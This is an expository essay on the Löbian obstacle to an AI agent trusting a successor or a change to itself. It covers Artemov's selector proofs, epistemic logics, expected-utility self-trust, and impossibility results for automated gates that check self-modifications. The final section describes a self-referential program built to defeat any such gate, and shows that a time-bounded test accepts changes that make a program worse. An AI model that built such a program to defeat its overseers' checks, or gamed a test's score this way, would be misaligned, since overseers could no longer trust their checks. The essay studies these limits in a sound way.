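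A may be false. For example, let A be b₃ → G, "if the gate is fully open, the village stays dry", and let t be the purported proof of A in a message to the successor. T proves that t contains an error, and therefore that if t is a valid proof of A, then A is true.

This does not cover a proof that nobody has found yet. For such a proof, we have only a variable x in place of t, and "for every x, x:A → A" is equivalent to the reflection statement □A → A.

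T can still prove something about every x at once:

T ⊢ for every x, □(x:A → A).

T proves that □(x:A → A) holds for every number x, where x inside the box stands for the numeral of that number. To prove this in T, suppose first that x codes a proof of A. Then □A, so □(x:A → A). If x does not code a proof of A, this can be verified by calculation, so □¬(x:A), and again □(x:A → A). T therefore proves that each instance of x:A → A is provable. To conclude that each instance is true, we would have to remove the box, and T does not allow that.

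### A proof of PA's consistency in PA

Let T be PA and A be ⊥. The instance x:⊥ → ⊥ then means that x does not code a proof of a contradiction, which Artemov writes as Consistent(x). Con(PA) is the single sentence "for every x, Consistent(x)". Artemov argues that this sentence is stronger than the claim David Hilbert wanted to prove when he asked for consistency proofs.

Hilbert was concerned with actual finite derivations, whose codes are 0, 1, 2 and so on. But PA's axioms also hold in "non-standard" structures, which contain extra elements larger than all of these numbers, and there "for every x" covers the extra elements too. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), some non-standard structure has an element x that satisfies x:⊥, but this x is not the code of any actual derivation. Artemov therefore expresses consistency by the infinite list Consistent(0), Consistent(1), Consistent(2), and so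 on.

To prove an infinite list, he uses a *selector proof*. It consists of a computable function s, which turns each number x into a proof of the statement with that number, and one ordinary proof in PA that s always succeeds:

PA ⊢ for every x, s(x):Consistent(x).

No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences, but for each n there is a formula that defines truth for sentences of complexity up to n. Given a derivation with code x, his function computes a bound n on the complexity of its lines. It then writes out a proof in PA that every line is true under the formula for n, since the axioms are true under it and the rules preserve truth. The sentence 0 = 1 is not true under this formula, so the derivation does not end with it.

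Artemov concludes that PA proves its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's theorem but disputes the common view that it rules out every consistency proof of this kind. Selector proofs also appear in ordinary mathematics. For example, a textbook proof of the principle of complete induction gives one recipe that yields a separate proof in PA for each formula.

The formula Artemov proves is easier to obtain than his construction suggests, because the argument by cases above already gives a selector. If x does not code a proof of a contradiction, the selector outputs the calculation that shows this. Otherwise, it derives Consistent(x) from the contradiction. PA proves that this selector always succeeds too. Artemov calls it "gerrymandered" because it would give the same answer even if x did code a proof of a contradiction. He also requires a selector to come from a convincing informal argument.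 In his defence, the standard account relies on informal judgement too. PA proves some contrived formulas that hold exactly when PA is consistent, and logicians dismiss them because they do not express consistency in the natural way.

That seems a fair reply about the meaning of "consistent". But an agent that checks only formal proofs cannot use the informal argument, and the formal result alone does not distinguish the good selector from the contrived one.

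### Would a selector proof satisfy the parent?

Under its original rule, the parent gains nothing from selector proofs, because Artemov shows that they add no theorems to PA. If PA proves s(n):F(n) for a particular n, then PA also proves F(n), by explicit reflection. So PA still does not prove □(b₃ → G) → (b₃ → G), and the parent still cannot prove that building the successor achieves G. Artemov writes that no logical barrier prevents formal systems from verifying "their actual derivations", and presents this as good news for AI. However, the parent's difficulty was with proofs that the successor has yet to find, since it could always check a finished proof.

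We could change the parent's rule. Let F(n) be "if the parent builds the successor and the adviser sends message n, the village stays dry". The new rule allows the parent to build the successor if

T ⊢ for every n, □F(n).

The parent can now approve the successor. If message n contains a valid proof that the recommended action achieves G, then T proves that the action achieves G, and so proves F(n). If it doesn't, T proves that the successor keeps the gate closed, which also gives F(n). This argument can be formalized in T for all n. If T proves only truths, every F(n) is true, so the approval is justified.

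However, the successor still follows the old rule. Suppose that it follows the new one too. It might then open the gate fully on receiving a proof of □B, where B is b₃ → G. (This is the special case of the new rule in which the statement after the box is the same for every n.) To approve this successor by the same argument, the parent would need

T ⊢ for every m, □(m:□B → B).

When m codes a proof of □B, T also proves m:□B by calculation, so this would give □B. T would therefore prove □□B → □B and, by Löb's theorem, □B. But □B is false, since T does not prove B. The new rule lets the parent approve a successor that uses the old rule, but not one that uses the new rule, so the same obstacle recurs with □B in place of B.

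Artemov reports that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), a limit of the same kind that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently pointed out to him in 2019. Suppose PA had such a proof, with selector s, and let x code a proof of a contradiction in PA + Con(PA). PA could verify by calculation that x codes such a proof, while s(x) would be a proof in PA that it does not. So PA would prove that if PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent, PA is inconsistent too. This is again □□⊥ → □⊥, which PA does not prove.

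By a related lemma, for any fixed finite set W of PA's axioms, PA proves that whatever follows from W is true. A parent that uses PA can therefore trust a successor that uses only W, including the successor's future proofs. But such a successor is weaker than its parent, as in the descending sequence of theories that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered. Artemov explains that the lemma is also why his selector must draw on more and more of PA's axioms as derivations become more complex. If one such W were enough for all the proofs s(x), PA would prove Con(PA).

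### Trust as an unproved belief

A more philosophical response is to accept Löb's theorem but deny that there is an obstacle. A formal proof manipulates symbols, and whether its conclusion is true depends on what the symbols refer to. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling may make no logical errors and still be wrong about the game. No agent can prove by logic alone that its symbols fit the world, but it must assume they do whenever it acts on its own proof. On this view, it can therefore make the same assumption about proofs that anyone else finds in the same logic.

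Demski asked how the belief would affect what the agent does. If "T is sound" becomes an axiom, the agent has a stronger theory, T′, and the obstacle returns for a successor that shares the belief and also uses T′. If the belief affects none of the agent's decisions, the agent acts as it did before and still refuses to build the successor.

The author answered that both agents may hold the belief but should accept only proofs in T. The belief matters when an agent applies a finished proof to the world, but it plays no part in the proof. He also thought that a definition of trust must be wrong if agents cannot trust themselves under it. He considered whether a successor would act on its proofs as intended to be a separate problem.

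Demski takes trusting an agent to mean giving it an important task, which is itself a decision. If the parent makes that decision using proofs in T, Löb's theorem applies. If the parent uses T′ and the successor uses T, the successor is weaker. Demski later conceded that he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle on the agent, but this concession does not provide the missing design.

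We can try writing the agent's trust in its successor into its rule. Suppose the agent may do a if T ⊢ a → G, or if it has verified that a only creates another agent with this same rule. Löb's theorem does not forbid such a program. The rule lets the agent build its successor without proving that the successor will achieve G.

Whether the permission is wise depends on the goal. If the goal is that the village never floods, and creating agents cannot cause a flood, we can see from outside T that a chain of such agents is safe, provided that T proves only truths. If the goal is for somebody to press a button, each agent may create another instead of pressing it, so that nobody ever does, which is the procrastination paradox again. Agents can rely on proofs without proving that they may do so, as the proposal says, but the designers then have to find out for themselves when this reliance achieves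 the goal.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists often describe an agent with a modal logic in which □A means that the agent knows A. These logics usually include the Truth axiom, □A → A, because nobody can know a falsehood. The axiom would give the parent the implication it needs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that Löb's theorem makes such logics contradictory.

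He identifies four ingredients in the proof of the theorem:

- distribution;
- necessitation;
- □A → □□A, which here means that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it;
- a self-referential sentence ψ with ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), like L in the ten-step proof.

The most common logic of knowledge, S5, includes distribution and necessitation, and □A → □□A follows from its other axioms. Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge, S4, has □A → □□A as an axiom. If we add the self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem holds in both. Applying necessitation to the Truth axiom gives □(□φ → φ), so by Löb's theorem □φ follows for every φ, which means the agent knows everything.

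The standard logic of belief, KD45, does not include Truth, since people can have false beliefs, but it includes the axiom that beliefs are consistent, ¬□⊥. This axiom is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so necessitation and Löb's theorem give □⊥, which contradicts the axiom. The same argument derives Gödel's second theorem from Löb's theorem.

None of these contradictions arises in the standard logics, because those logics do not contain the self-referential sentences. In a model with a single world that is accessible from itself, □A always has the same truth value as A, so all the axioms of S5, S4 and KD45 are true. If φ is false in that world, □(□φ → φ) is true and □φ is false, so none of the three logics proves Löb's axiom. No sentence in this model can serve as ψ, because ψ would have to be equivalent to its own negation.

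Ahrenbach recognises that these logics avoid the trouble if they exclude such sentences. He objects that people can understand sentences about their own knowledge, so a realistic logic should include them. He also points out that game theorists already use a self-referential notion, common knowledge: φ is common knowledge exactly when φ is true and everybody knows that φ is common knowledge. But this kind of self-reference is harmless, because in the one-world model we can give "φ is common knowledge" the same truth value as φ. So the example does not show that standard logics already contain sentences like ψ.

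Ahrenbach proposes two logics that give up □A → □□A. Both have separate boxes for knowledge (K) and belief (B), and both keep distribution, necessitation, Truth for K, and the axiom that knowledge implies belief. In the stronger logic, agents believe φ only if their beliefs leave open that they know φ, while in the weaker one, only their knowledge has to leave this open. A drawback of both is that an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it, though some philosophers would consider that an improvement.

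Löb's theorem can no longer be derived, because step 5 of the ten-step proof is missing. But adding self-referential sentences still produces a contradiction. For example, ψ can be the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence", with ψ ↔ ¬Kψ added as a theorem.

1. Kψ → ψ (Truth)
2. ¬Kψ (line 1 and ψ → ¬Kψ)
3. ψ (line 2 and ¬Kψ → ψ)
4. Kψ (necessitation applied to line 3)

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, and the derivation does not use □A → □□A or even distribution.

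A sentence about belief also leads to a contradiction. Suppose that ψ ↔ ¬Bψ is a theorem. If the agent knew ψ, then ψ would be true and the agent would also believe it, which would make ψ false. So ¬Kψ is a theorem, and by necessitation the agent knows ¬Kψ. Kψ is then incompatible with what the agent knows, so by the weaker logic's axiom the agent does not believe ψ. This makes ψ a theorem, so by necessitation the agent knows ψ, which contradicts ¬Kψ. The stronger logic proves everything that the weaker one does, so it reaches the same contradiction.

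Ahrenbach's logics, like S5, are therefore consistent until the self-referential sentences are added. They would not suit the parent in any case. If "the agent knows A" means that T proves A, then □A → □□A is a theorem about searches for proofs, and a designer cannot drop it. The designer has to drop Truth instead, as in GL. Ahrenbach considers dropping Truth but rejects it for knowledge, because an agent could then know something false.

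### Expected utility instead of proof

So far, the parent has needed a proof that building the successor achieves G. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust itself. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport try to show this for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by the agent's own probabilities.

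Under a different definition, one agent trusts another if the first does not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. To trust its later self, an agent then only has to find that no available modification has a higher expected utility than leaving that self unchanged, rather than prove that the later self will succeed.

Their agents use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent responds to an observation in the way it would have wanted to commit to before making it. A *policy* specifies a response to every possible observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to respond to other observations in a particular way.

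The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes the environment is *fair*, meaning that the payoff depends on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it. (The troll in the second version of Troll Bridge is unfair by this standard, because its response depends on the agent's reason for crossing.) For any policy that includes self-modifications, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without them, and by fairness it is worth just as much. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

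Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that fixes all its responses in advance leaves no decisions to a later self, so it hardly needs to trust that self. They want a theorem for agents that cannot predict what their later selves will do, such as a parent agent whose successor can find actions the parent missed.

They therefore consider an agent that chooses one response at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and the experimenter erases its memory of the first choice before telling it that this is the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too, although it would get more by pressing green both times. An agent with this problem has a good reason to modify itself, so any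 theorem about self-trust has to exclude such cases.

One way is to assume that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its responses also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. This yields a theorem, but Demski and colleagues object that the assumption directly supplies the agent's trust in itself. Their main theorem relies more on the agent's reasoning about its own decision procedure. The theorem concerns a self-modification, available to the agent when it observes o, that forces it to do a when it observes a different o′.

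1. Making the modification is worth exactly as much as only pretending to make it, given that the agent will do a at o′ anyway. (This is a fairness assumption. Each modification may change only one response and may not force further modifications.)
2. This is worth at most as much as the best pair of responses to o and o′ with no self-modification at o.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well as this if its response at o′ is whatever its calculation of the best pair selects, even though it does not know which response that is.
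4. The agent is certain that its ordinary rule, which considers one response at a time, selects the same response at o′. (This excludes coordination problems.)
5. The agent is certain that it will follow its ordinary rule.

So the modification is worth no more than the best action at o that does not modify the agent.

Step 3 is the closest counterpart of the reflection statement. The parent needed "if the successor proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G". The new agent needs to expect that whatever its later calculation selects will be at least as good as the best option it can now identify. Löb's theorem does not rule out this expectation, but the agent does not derive it, because the theorem about the new agent takes it as an assumption.

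Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong, comparing it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. The proof also requires an agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which raises problems of self-reference that the theorem does not solve. They call their results mathematical sketches and hope to improve them by building on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

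The result is also narrower than the parent's question. It shows that an agent has no reason to change one of its own responses, but not that the agent would build a separate, more capable successor or that either would achieve G. Still, this proposal changes the problem more than the others do, because an agent no longer has to prove that it will succeed before leaving itself unchanged.

### Is there a limit on checking modifications in general?

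Developers who let an AI system propose changes to itself usually need an automatic way to check them, such as a set of tests or a second AI system. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call such a check a gate, meaning a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed replacement. They prove that no gate accepts all genuine improvements and nothing else.

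In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program p scores 0. For any gate, one can write a program q that contains its own code, runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, and outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no better than p or rejects an improvement.

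Moser and colleagues extend the result to gates that use random numbers and have an error rate of at most one third. The result also applies to programs that only have to find one improvement in any list of proposals that contains one. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to find, but q still exists. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a human.

This limit is different from Löb's, though both proofs use self-reference. Moser and colleagues mention the Löbian obstacle only as related work, and say their theorem about single proposals is close to one Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem implies that if a property depends only on a program's outputs, and some programs have it and others don't, then no program can decide for every program whether it has the property.

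The parent in the sluice-gate example resembles what they call a proof-carrying gate, which accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that the change is an improvement. If the proof system is sound, such a gate never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones, because a program can list every change the gate would accept but no program can list every improvement. A stronger theory lets the gate accept more improvements, but never all of them. By contrast, a gate whose theory trusts T can approve the sluice-gate successor at once. Unlike q, that successor is also not designed to defeat anyone's decision.

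The program q is closer to Gödel's sentence than to Henkin's. Suppose the gate accepts q exactly when a limited search finds a proof in T that q is better than p. Then q is better than p exactly when the search finds no such proof. If T proves only truths, the search finds no such proof, so the gate rejects q even though q is better than p.

Bounding computation also affects the two limits differently. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that Löbian arguments can still apply to a limited proof search. But a gate can test every proposal and make no mistakes about the scores if there are finitely many proposals and each program is scored only on what it does within a fixed time. The program q no longer defeats the gate, because running the gate takes longer than the time allowed for q.

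Such a gate can still accept changes that make the program worse, because it checks only the bounded score. Suppose a test has four tasks and a time limit. The original program solves all four tasks, but none within the limit. Its replacement solves one in time, solves two slowly and gets one wrong. The next program solves two in time and gets two wrong. The gate accepts both changes because the score rises from 0 to 1 to 2, but the number of tasks the program can solve falls from four to three to two. This example from Moser and colleagues involves no self-reference, and a test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.
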